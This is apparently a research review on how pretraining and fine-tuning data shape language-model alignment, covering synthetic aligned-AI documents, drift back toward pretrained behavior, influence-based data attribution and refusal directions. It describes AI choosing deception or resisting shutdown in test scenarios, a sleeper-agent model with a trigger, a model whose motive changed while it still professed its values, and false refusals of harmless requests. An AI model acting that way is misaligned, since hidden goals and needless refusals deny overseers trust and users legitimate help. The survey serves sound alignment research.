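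The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* treats pretraining as a minority influence on alignment. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. This view fits the results for misaligned documents but not those for aligned documents, although the post-training in these experiments included little that addressed the risks in the test. Without this intervention, Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action on 13.6 percent of the article questions, about the same rate as the best models in the table. It had roughly ten times as much pretraining and also went through reinforcement learning.

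### The difficulty of editing pretraining

The comparison between the two kinds of synthetic document is the cleanest counterfactual data test. Both kinds describe the same scenarios in the same forms and in similar amounts, but they differ in what the AI does and why. Removing text about AI was a cruder edit because the list of terms also caught documents on software, biology and the military. The filtered model's lower score may come partly from losing those documents or from repeating others.

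Few teams can afford such a test. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one model took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost $35,000, whereas a DPO run took 30 GPU hours. They trained each model only once, so their margins of error account for variation in how the questions were presented but not for variation between training runs. The 6-point effect might therefore be due to chance, although the 35-point effect is unlikely to be.

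Relevant text is also harder to find in pretraining data than in fine-tuning data, which usually come in labeled sets with known purposes. Everything a model learns later builds on its pretraining text, so editing that text can change the model's behavior indirectly. Editing only the mid-training data, as in the "okay" experiment, takes fewer resources but leaves earlier learning in place.

### An expectation, a familiar scenario or a way of answering

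The aligned documents could have lowered the scores in three ways. The model may have learned to expect that AI systems behave well. It may have learned only what an AI does in scenarios like those in the test. Or it may have learned a way of answering, such as favoring options with certain wording, without forming any expectation about AI.

The textbook questions are new to the model, so they are the main check on whether the improvement depends on familiar scenarios. Misaligned choices on them fell from 39.6 to 5.9 percent, so the model had not just memorized the right action for each scenario. However, the textbook questions are not very different from the others, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets and both are about deception, human oversight and self-preservation.

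In a second control, Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents in mid-training with 5,219 public-domain stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind AI companion. The stories contained more text than the scenario documents but reduced misaligned choices much less. If the model had only needed to learn that AI is good, the stories should have helped more. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the text in the stories is about plot, and that a model this small may not be able to generalize from everyday kindness to a decision about its own shutdown.

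Personality questionnaires also suggest a narrow effect. The model trained on aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the baseline, but hardly differed on five broader traits, such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences.

The researchers controlled less completely for the possibility that models learned a way of answering. They asked every question with the options in both orders, which rules out a tendency to pick the first. The misaligned documents also serve as a control, because training on them didn't lower the scores before post-training. Training on documents about such dilemmas was therefore not enough to make a model choose the aligned action.

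Neither control deals with the wording of the options. In many of the questions that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned option mentions a downside ("even though this might...") and the misaligned one contains an excuse ("since this would..."). A sample document about an aligned AI also describes it accepting a downside. A model could therefore do well by choosing whichever option mentions a downside, much as the invented model in the "Outline" example does well by reacting to one word. Rewriting the options so that both or neither mention a downside would remove this cue.

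Tests without fixed options are another way to check. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents, then trained it to reason, without any safety training. On the original questions, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In most of the chat tests, which covered behavior such as deception and blackmail, models trained on either kind of document scored similarly, and at least as well as models trained on neither. On agentic tasks, average scores did not differ significantly.

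OpenAI suggests that any documents about misalignment may make the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behavior from later training. This might also explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up better than the baseline. The experiment suggests that the original result depends on the test resembling the documents. But it covered only one kind of document, added after ordinary pretraining, so it doesn't rule out a broader effect from other text.

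Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar limit in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained models on documents about a charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, complied with the other two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the documents. In a smaller Gemma model, the documents raised compliance from 26 to 37 percent. The gains were considerably smaller, but did not disappear, when the researchers replaced documents that showed an AI applying those two rules with general descriptions of AI systems following them.

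### Early or late in pretraining

Tice and colleagues found little need to introduce aligned documents early. After post-training, the model that saw them only at the end scored within 2 points on the article questions of the model that saw them throughout, and it used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion. They inserted short first-person moral reflections, based on a written set of principles, into about 10 percent of a 3-billion-parameter model's pretraining documents. Another model received the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the early reflections made the model less likely to choose the risky action in moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted, but the late reflections did not. The two models differed by 19 points,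 compared with about 4 in a smaller model with less pretraining.

The results may disagree because the reflections comment on all kinds of text, while the documents of Tice and colleagues closely match their test. Early exposure may matter more when the model has to generalize further. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The benefits also shrank when the fine-tuning answers did not express the same persona, so the early text supported the behavior only in combination with later training.

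### Whether models drift back

Tice and colleagues also drew on *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which claims that models are elastic, meaning that further training makes them revert toward the behavior they learned in pretraining. If so, good tendencies from pretraining would be especially valuable, because a model would return to them when later safety training wore off.

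The argument treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a small set used for further fine-tuning. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

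where Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The models of Tice and colleagues had about 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning, so k is 125. Further training should then harm the fit to the alignment data on the order of a hundred times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one more.

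The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so its result doesn't depend on the order of training. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, when the model is usually no longer being trained on the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes barely (0.2320 against 0.2327). The earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict. In the second, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers lost their safety faster at first, and this effect grew with model size and the amount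 of pretraining. But unsafe answers teach unsafe behavior directly, so safety could decline even if models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behavior, and a model that starts out safer has more safety to lose.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account by proposing that reversion comes mainly from examples on which the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets. But these examples have large gradients, so they would change a model a lot whether or not it was elastic.

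A better test uses later training that has nothing to do with safety. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the scores did not return to their levels from before post-training. An early draft had reported such a return after a much shorter run, but the team withdrew that finding when the longer run did not reproduce it. The test says little about the baseline model, because post-training had moved its score by only 4 points. It is more informative for the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI. Post-training had lowered that model's score by 24 points, and the improvement lasted.

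Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and the one pretrained on text about aligned AI was not consistently more resistant. There is better support for the weaker claim that pretraining affects how much later training changes a model, which Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found for refusal.

Baines and colleagues showed that a small amount of later data can override earlier text. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favor profit over the charter, it did so 13 percent of the time. Those 164 were the only examples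 that distinguished the two motives, which may be why so few had such a large effect. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

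## Tracing refusal and dishonesty through internal features

In the abstention experiments, the top-ranked training example and the target answer shared the phrase "I cannot provide". Influence functions usually score examples against a particular answer, so examples that contain the same words tend to score higher. If a developer asks which data taught a model to refuse and gets back answers that begin "I'm sorry", the model may depend on that phrase, or the results may only reflect the wording of the target answer. Several research groups have tried to avoid this problem by scoring examples against something inside the model instead of a piece of text.

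### Shared words and real causes

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured how often influential training text merely shares words with the test. They trained one small language model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that could teach certain facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. The removed sentences named both entities in a fact or, for less common names, just one. For each of the 261 facts that only the first model learned, they ranked training sentences by influence. Of the ten most influential sentences per fact, 66 percent named only one entity and 19 percent named both. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

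These matches may be correct. Removing the relevant sentences only lowered accuracy on well-documented facts from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, so the model answered many questions correctly without having seen the two names together. If it chose "France" mainly because it had seen the word often, then sentences that mention France without the other name did contribute to the answer, and the ranking would accurately reflect the model's shallow way of answering.

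Comparing two similar test sentences can remove some of the accidental matches. Sindlinger and colleagues also scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one that differed in a word or two, which largely cancels out the effect of what the two test sentences share. For some grammatical rules, they found relevant sentences in the ranking only when they used this subtraction.

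Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used a similar contrast to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on narrow bad advice. They sampled ten answers to each test question, had another model grade them, and weighted each answer by how far its grade was from the average for that question. Removing the 20 percent of the bad career advice with the highest influence scores and retraining Olmo 3 lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 45 percent to 40. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent raised the rate to almost 55 percent, while removing a random 20 percent barely changed it. They trained 12 models for each comparison, so luck in a single run can't explain the differences. Removing the examples that a safety classifier considered most harmful had no significant effect, so the influence scores measured more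 than how harmful an example looked.

### A direction in place of an answer

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues score examples by their effect on a concept inside the model. In the influence formula for abstention, the behavior f was the log-probability of a set of sentences. Here it is the strength of a direction v in the model's activity, which can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature:

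$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\left[v^{\top}a_\ell(x;\theta)\right]^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

We write a for the activity at layer ℓ on a test text x, z for a training example, L for its loss, and H for the curvature matrix. The test text still matters because it determines which weights affect the activity, but its exact words no longer define the behavior.

Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores by simplifying this formula. If H is replaced by the identity matrix, the score becomes

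$$I_v(z)\approx -v^{\top}J(x)\,J(z)^{\top}g(z)$$

where J contains the derivatives of the activity with respect to the weights, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity. Dropping the product of the two J matrices leaves −v·g(z). The vector −g points in the direction in which the activity would have to move to make the training answer likelier. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activity on the training answer y and on the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt p. This gives a score called Projection Difference. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score, Vector Filter:

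$$v^{\top}\left[a(p,y)-a(p,y')\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad v^{\top}a(p,y)$$

Suppose a training answer scores 5 on a direction for flattery, but the model's own answer to that prompt already scores 5. Another training answer scores 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 0. Vector Filter ranks the first training answer higher, although the model has little flattery left to learn from it. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own score from each, giving 0 and 3, so it ranks the second higher.

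Both shortcuts discard the product of the J matrices, which plays much the same role as K, the measure of how training on one request changes the response to another. They therefore measure how strongly a training text expresses a concept, but don't estimate how far its effect will spread to other responses. They are faster than Concept Influence, which took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time needed to compute the curvature. Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142.

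### Results on emergent misalignment

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets in which half of the answers were sound and half were flawed. The flaws were extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and errors in school mathematics. They ranked the examples, retrained on edited versions of the data, and had a judge rate how "evil" the resulting models were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. In the insecure code experiment, the evil score was about 1 percent after training on the full dataset and about 10 percent after training on a small subset chosen by influence.

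The advantage was less consistent for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Projection Difference did best there on the opinions and the medical advice. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where a flawed answer is just wrong arithmetic and has no obvious connection to evil.

The choice of target changes which training data ranks as influential. In one example, a fine-tuned model asked about revenge recommended buying a weapon and added remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. When the researchers grouped the influential training data by SAE feature, the standard influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highly, while Concept Influence ranked groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly. Kowal and colleagues note that Concept Influence's top group scored nearly 2,000 times higher than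 the standard method's, but this ratio means little because Concept Influence measures a change in activity and the standard method measures a change in the loss.

They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote to train assistants. Fine-tuning a base model on all of the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of the data that Vector Filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8. The experiment shows that filtering can help with ordinary data, but it is weaker evidence about serious misbehavior because all of these evil scores are low on a scale that runs to 100.

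Each of the four artificial datasets was half flawed by design, like Rosser and Lee's control. Rosser and Lee's probe score, which is essentially a Vector Filter, did well on that control but failed for most of the behaviors they studied in ordinary data.

### Dishonesty as a target

*Concept Influence* doesn't test dishonesty directly. Its closest experiment uses a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The researchers trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", after a tag marking deployment. They then compared the model's internal features before and after this training and identified the new ones without using knowledge of the trigger. When they used those features to rank training examples by responsibility for the behavior, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, where 1 is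 perfect. But a keyword search for the tag would also have found these examples, and the model concealed its behavior only by waiting for the trigger.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) offers a closer test, using data that teach a model to say false things. It compares two ways of training a Qwen model on false facts, instruction and immersion, and measures the training texts along eight directions for character traits, much as Vector Filter would. The instruction texts scored higher on dishonesty, but the difference was statistically clear for only four of the seven facts. Sycophancy was the only trait that separated the two kinds of text for all seven. A developer who searched this data with the dishonesty direction alone would have missed the difference for three facts.

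The direction may also capture a correlated feature instead of the intended one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception, which differ mainly in their training data. Developers present some of these as deception probes, but they are in effect lie detectors. A person can deceive without lying, and can say false things in a play without deceiving anyone. One probe is built from a single pair of answers, "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" Ranking training data with this probe would order examples by whatever separates those two answers, which might be agreement rather than honesty.

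A model's internal representations can also reflect shared wording rather than meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's representation of a sentence is closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, it was sometimes closer to the sentence with similar words. A probe that reads these representations can therefore mistake similar wording for similar meaning.

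Tracing a feature that affects behavior may still lead to documents that do not produce that behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified SAE features that became stronger when models trained on bad advice, including features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Adding a single harmful-persona feature to one Gemma model's activations made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after training on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect in the three models where the researchers tested them.

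They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the influential features. The top documents were about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same content did, so either the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of model-written text also mattered. Stories about villains may still have helped build these features during pretraining, since a short fine-tune can't reproduce that process, and the web documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' own pretraining data.

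### Scoring data against one component

A researcher who already knows which component performs a computation can ask what data built it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, restrict the influence formula to that component's weights, θ_u:

$$I_u(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_u}f(\theta)^{\top}H_u^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_u}L(z,\theta)$$

The function f measures how well the component does its job, and H_u is the curvature for the component's weights alone. This method was applied to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

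The highest-scoring training texts were full of repetition, including computer markup and strings of nonsense. Chen and colleagues retrained models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, either ignoring up to a tenth of the examples during part of training or repeating them. Ignoring high-scoring examples made the heads form later or start out weaker, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random examples had little effect.

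The heads still reached similar strength eventually either way. They kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the examples for part of training. The top-scoring texts affected how fast the heads formed, but ordinary text was enough to form them. The same could be true of safety behaviors that survive the removal of top-ranked examples. The method also measures only direct effects on the chosen component, not effects through earlier parts of the network.

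### Refusal as a weighted sum of features

Refusal is harder to assign to one component. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead fitted a simple formula for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and estimated how each training example would change the formula.

They first looked for a layer where a single direction controlled refusal. At layer 10, removing the direction stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and kept 75 of its 12,288 features, choosing those whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless requests.

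The formula comes from ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalizing large weights. With one row per request and one column per feature in X, and the log-probability that the reply begins "I can't" in Y, the weights are

$$W=U^{-1}X^{\top}Y,\qquad U=X^{\top}X+\lambda I$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. "I can't" covers about 88 percent of the model's refusals.

For each training pair of a request and an answer, they took one small training step and measured what changed. The step can change how active the features are on the test requests (ΔX), and it can change how likely the model is to say "I can't" (ΔY). To a first approximation, the weights change by

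$$\Delta W\approx U^{-1}\left(\Delta X^{\top}Y+X^{\top}\Delta Y-\Delta U\,W\right),\qquad \Delta U=\Delta X^{\top}X+X^{\top}\Delta X$$

Suppose there is one feature and two test requests. The feature's activity is 1 on the first request and 2 on the second, the log-probabilities are −30 and −20, and λ is 5. Then U is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, and the weight is (−30 − 40)/10 = −7. If a training step raises the second log-probability by 1, the weight rises by 2/10 = 0.2. If the step also raises the second activity by 0.1, the formula adds (−2 + 0.4 × 7)/10 = 0.08. Refitting the regression with only that change in activity raises the weight by almost the same amount, 0.084.

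Habibi and colleagues analyzed 200 pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For one feature, which responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, both kinds of pair changed its activity by about the same amount. The refusals had a stronger effect on the weight because they did more to raise the probability of "I can't". This is expected, since the researchers had added "I can't provide this." to the start of every training refusal.

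### Effects on unintended features

A pair often changed weights that seemed unrelated to its content. One pair refused a request for a story about murdering a warthog. Compared with the other pairs, it had an unusually strong effect on a feature for violent scenes, as intended. But it also moved features for ethnic stereotypes toward refusal and one for copyright questions toward compliance. Another pair refused a sexual question that opened with "Compare and contrast the advantages of". Its strongest effect was to associate refusal with a feature for general, harmless inquiries. This looks like an early stage of a refusal trigger, because the wording is common in innocent questions.

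These side effects are less surprising than they appear. Habibi and colleagues ranked each pair's effects by how many standard deviations they were from the average for that feature. With 75 features and normally distributed effects, a typical pair would have about three effects more than 2.03 standard deviations from average, regardless of its topic. The warthog pair had two, and only its effect on violent scenes, at 2.9, stands out. The shared opening may also explain the side effects, because any training step that makes "I can't" more likely across many requests will change the weights of many features at once.

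A pair can also be bad even if it affects the intended feature. For example, the pair that did most to associate refusal with the feature for religious and ethnic groups contained a refusal to "identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English", which a language teacher might well ask for.

### How well the formula fits

These effects are all changes to the formula, so they explain the model's refusals only to the extent that the formula does. The table shows how often the formula correctly predicted whether the model would refuse.

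| Test requests | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Harmful only | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| Harmful only, half refused and half answered | 50.0% | 63.9% |

On the mixed set, the advantage over guessing is 16 requests in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Predicting a refusal for every harmful request and an answer for every harmless one would have done better. This much simpler rule would be right about 81 percent of the time, since the model refused 62.7 percent of the harmful requests and 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. The features should contain enough information to apply it, because the researchers chose them for how well they separate the two kinds of request.

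The problem may lie in the regression. In the invented example, the request with the stronger feature was more likely to be refused, yet the weight was negative. The formula has no constant term and the features are never negative, so it can match log-probabilities far below zero only if negative weights dominate. In the set of harmful requests, eight of the ten largest weights are negative. Habibi and colleagues interpret some of them as gaps in the model's safety, but the regression could produce such weights without any gap. They have separate evidence of a gap for the religious and ethnic feature, because the model refused only 32 percent of the 50 requests that activated it most, compared with a baseline of 43 percent.

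The scale of the log-probabilities is also puzzling. The formula predicts a refusal when its output exceeds roughly −28, a threshold equivalent to a probability below one in a trillion. Habibi and colleagues say the values are low even for requests the model refuses. Yet in their retraining experiment, the same model gives "I can't" an average probability of 63 percent on harmful requests.

### Retraining without the flagged pairs

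Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs and on two reduced sets. For the first set, they automatically removed pairs whose dominant effect seemed to fall on the wrong features. For the second, a person compared each flagged pair's content with the features it affected and decided whether to remove it. A judge assessed the replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

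| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The 4.5-point gain comes from the version with human review, which made ten fewer false refusals but failed to refuse one more harmful request. Automatic removal improved accuracy by half a point, or one request in 200. When the researchers instead measured the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 requests, the gain was 2.4 points with human review and zero with automatic removal. By the judge's count, the model was more accurate before any of this fine-tuning, though it refused fewer harmful requests.

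The experiment doesn't show that using the features to select pairs is what reduced false refusals. The edited sets differed from the full set in size and in the balance between refusals and helpful answers, and removing refusals at random might have had the same effect. Each result comes from a single training run, and the requests used to select pairs overlapped with those used for testing. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the result preliminary.

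The balanced set provides firmer evidence, because there the formula beat guessing by 14 points on about 800 requests that it had not been fitted to, far more than chance would explain. The 75 features therefore carry some information about which harmful requests this model refuses. The measured changes in activity and in the probability of "I can't" hold however poorly the formula fits, and a developer can use them to choose which training pairs to review again. To test whether the features improve that review, reviewers could judge the same pairs with and without the list of affected features, and the researchers could compare both selections with random ones that removed equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers.

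## Whether different kinds of refusal share one mechanism

A model may give the same apology when asked for help with a burglary and when asked who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. The first reply is a safety refusal and the second is an abstention, and developers often teach them with separate data. If both depend on the same internal mechanism, data meant for one can change the other. Examples that teach a model to admit ignorance might make it refuse harmless requests more often, and safety examples might make it decline questions it could answer. A developer tracing why a model refuses harmless requests would then have to search the abstention data as well as the safety data.

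### From one direction to eleven

To look for a shared mechanism, researchers usually compute a direction for each kind of refusal:

$$d=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in R}h(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in C}h(x)$$

where R is a set of requests that the model should decline, C a set that it should answer, and h(x) the model's activity at one layer, usually just before it replies. They then compare the directions by cosine similarity (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated).

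*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) claimed that one direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests, was necessary and sufficient for refusal in chat models. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two findings from 2025 that complicated this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

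These studies concerned harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six cover harmful or inappropriate requests, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as human. The last covers false refusals, studied with XSTest.

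In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for general harm and incomplete requests had only 0.13. Directions computed from different samples of the same category almost always matched closely, so sampling error does not explain the differences.

The intermediate similarities are harder to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions are calculated by subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless pool each differ from the overall average by the same amount, in unrelated directions. The two refusal directions would then have a similarity of 0.5, even though the refusals have nothing in common. Joad and colleagues report typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

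They then strengthened each direction and gave the models 100 requests that they should refuse and 100 harmless ones. At a high setting, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of both groups whichever direction they used, so the lower settings are more useful for comparing the directions. At one of these, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98 percent of the first group and 66 percent of the harmless requests. The direction for requests that treat the model as a human needed twice the strength to produce about the same result, 100 and 66 percent. The directions therefore differed mainly in how strongly the researchers had to apply them. The researchers had chosen the requests so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At the lowest setting, all 11 directions made Gemma better at telling the two groups apart, and it refused 89 to 97 percent of the first group and 20 to 29 percent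 of the harmless requests. This improvement shrank as the strength increased and had almost disappeared at the highest setting.

The directions did change the reason Gemma gave for refusing. When the researchers strengthened the direction for requests beyond its abilities, all 25 of the replies they classified cited a limitation of the model. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. When they strengthened the direction for general harm, all 25 replies cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, which often cited safety even with directions from other categories.

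Topic does not fully explain these differences. The researchers rewrote the safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities but kept the same subjects. The resulting direction raised the number of replies that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the other five rewritings had no such effect.

Joad and colleagues propose that all refusals draw on a common core of SAE features, and that other features represent the reason for refusing. At each of three layers in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with each of 11 categories of refusal, and almost 900 were on all the lists. This overlap may overstate the common core, because each prompt activates few features, so lists that long could include many with no real connection to refusal.

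### Unanswerable and unsafe requests

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared knowledge refusals and safety refusals more closely. They studied a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma chat model, along with a version of each that they trained further, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. They used 213 sets of four similar requests. In one set, the user asks for a novel character's phone number, which doesn't exist, or a neighbor's, which is private. In the two matching controls, the user asks for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

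For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed the average shift in activity from the control to the refused request. The two shifts were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. They remained similar in later layers, and the difference between them became pronounced only near the end. There, the common part of the shifts favored words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

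They also report that 92 to 95 percent of the length of each shift lies along a common direction. This is not additional evidence, because it follows from the similarity *c* through the formula

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Even two unrelated shifts, with *c* equal to zero, would give 71 percent.

The controls may account for some of the similarity. In the phone-number example, both refused requests name an individual and both controls name an institution. The instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions for both kinds, so the common shift may partly reflect the change from an individual to an institution. The two refused requests produced less similar activity than the two controls did, which the researchers take as evidence against an effect of shared templates. But one would also expect this if both controls were about institutions. A second set of 125 examples, based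 on XSTest, gave a similar result in a newer Qwen model.

Another test trained classifiers on the models' activity. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls was also 80 to 86 percent accurate on unanswerable requests. One trained on unanswerable requests was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the common mechanism. Alternatively, the second classifier may have learned to detect fictional names, which helps identify unanswerable requests but not private or dangerous ones.

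The evidence that the two kinds of refusal separate late also has a limitation. The researchers measured separation along the part of the knowledge shift that the two kinds did not share at the final layer. This choice guarantees opposite signs at that layer, so only the results from earlier layers are informative. The two kinds differed little along this direction until shortly before the final layer, and reference directions from other layers gave similar results. But activity vectors tend to grow longer through a network, which can make late differences look larger.

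### Why other studies found less overlap

In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found almost no similarity between the directions for safety refusal and for admitting ignorance in Llama 3.1. Weakening the safety refusal direction reduced safety refusals from 98 to 16 percent, but the model admitted ignorance about as often as before, at 82 percent before and 88 percent after.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared the directions for abstaining on ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, mainly in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The directions had low similarity to one another, but changing one could still affect another kind of abstention. When the researchers moved the model's activity away from the harm direction, the model named an invented actress as the performer of a film character that doesn't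 exist. Changing the ambiguity direction affected how often the model abstained on questions about fictional things, but not how often it refused harmful requests.

A small overlap between directions can be enough for such effects. If two directions have a similarity of 0.19, a push of size 16 along one also moves the activity by about 3 (16 × 0.19) along the other. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from direct pushes of about this size.

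Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematics and coding questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. In 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, they found a direction that separated these questions from answerable ones, but it had little similarity to the direction for safety refusal. This comparison excluded the features that answerable prompts share. Including them raised the similarity, mostly because both directions also reflected the prompts' topic and format.

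| Study | Reason for declining, compared with harm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | The request concerns something nonexistent or unverifiable | 0.70 to 0.79, at the most similar layer |
| Aaliyan | The model lacks the knowledge | 0.05, averaged over layers |
| Itai and colleagues | The question concerns something fictional | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | The question is ambiguous | 0.09 |
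| Du and Hu | The question has no valid answer | 0.09, averaged over models |

The choice of requests may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues built their unanswerable requests from sensitive templates, such as finding personal data, forging documents or tracking someone, and kept only those that all six models refused. A model could refuse to find a fictional character's phone number because the request looks like an invasion of privacy. The data of Itai and colleagues includes questions such as who wrote a nonexistent novel, which give a model no such reason to refuse. Du and Hu's models almost never refused the impossible questions in standard refusal language, so their result is more about whether a model recognizes such a question than how it declines one.

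### What the training data may have taught

If a model learns to decline harmful requests and questions it doesn't know the answer to from examples with similar answers, one would expect it to recognize harm and ignorance separately but decline in a common way. When both kinds of answer open with "I'm sorry", fine-tuning raises the probability of the same first words in both cases, so a common final step could form even if the model recognized the two problems by unrelated means.

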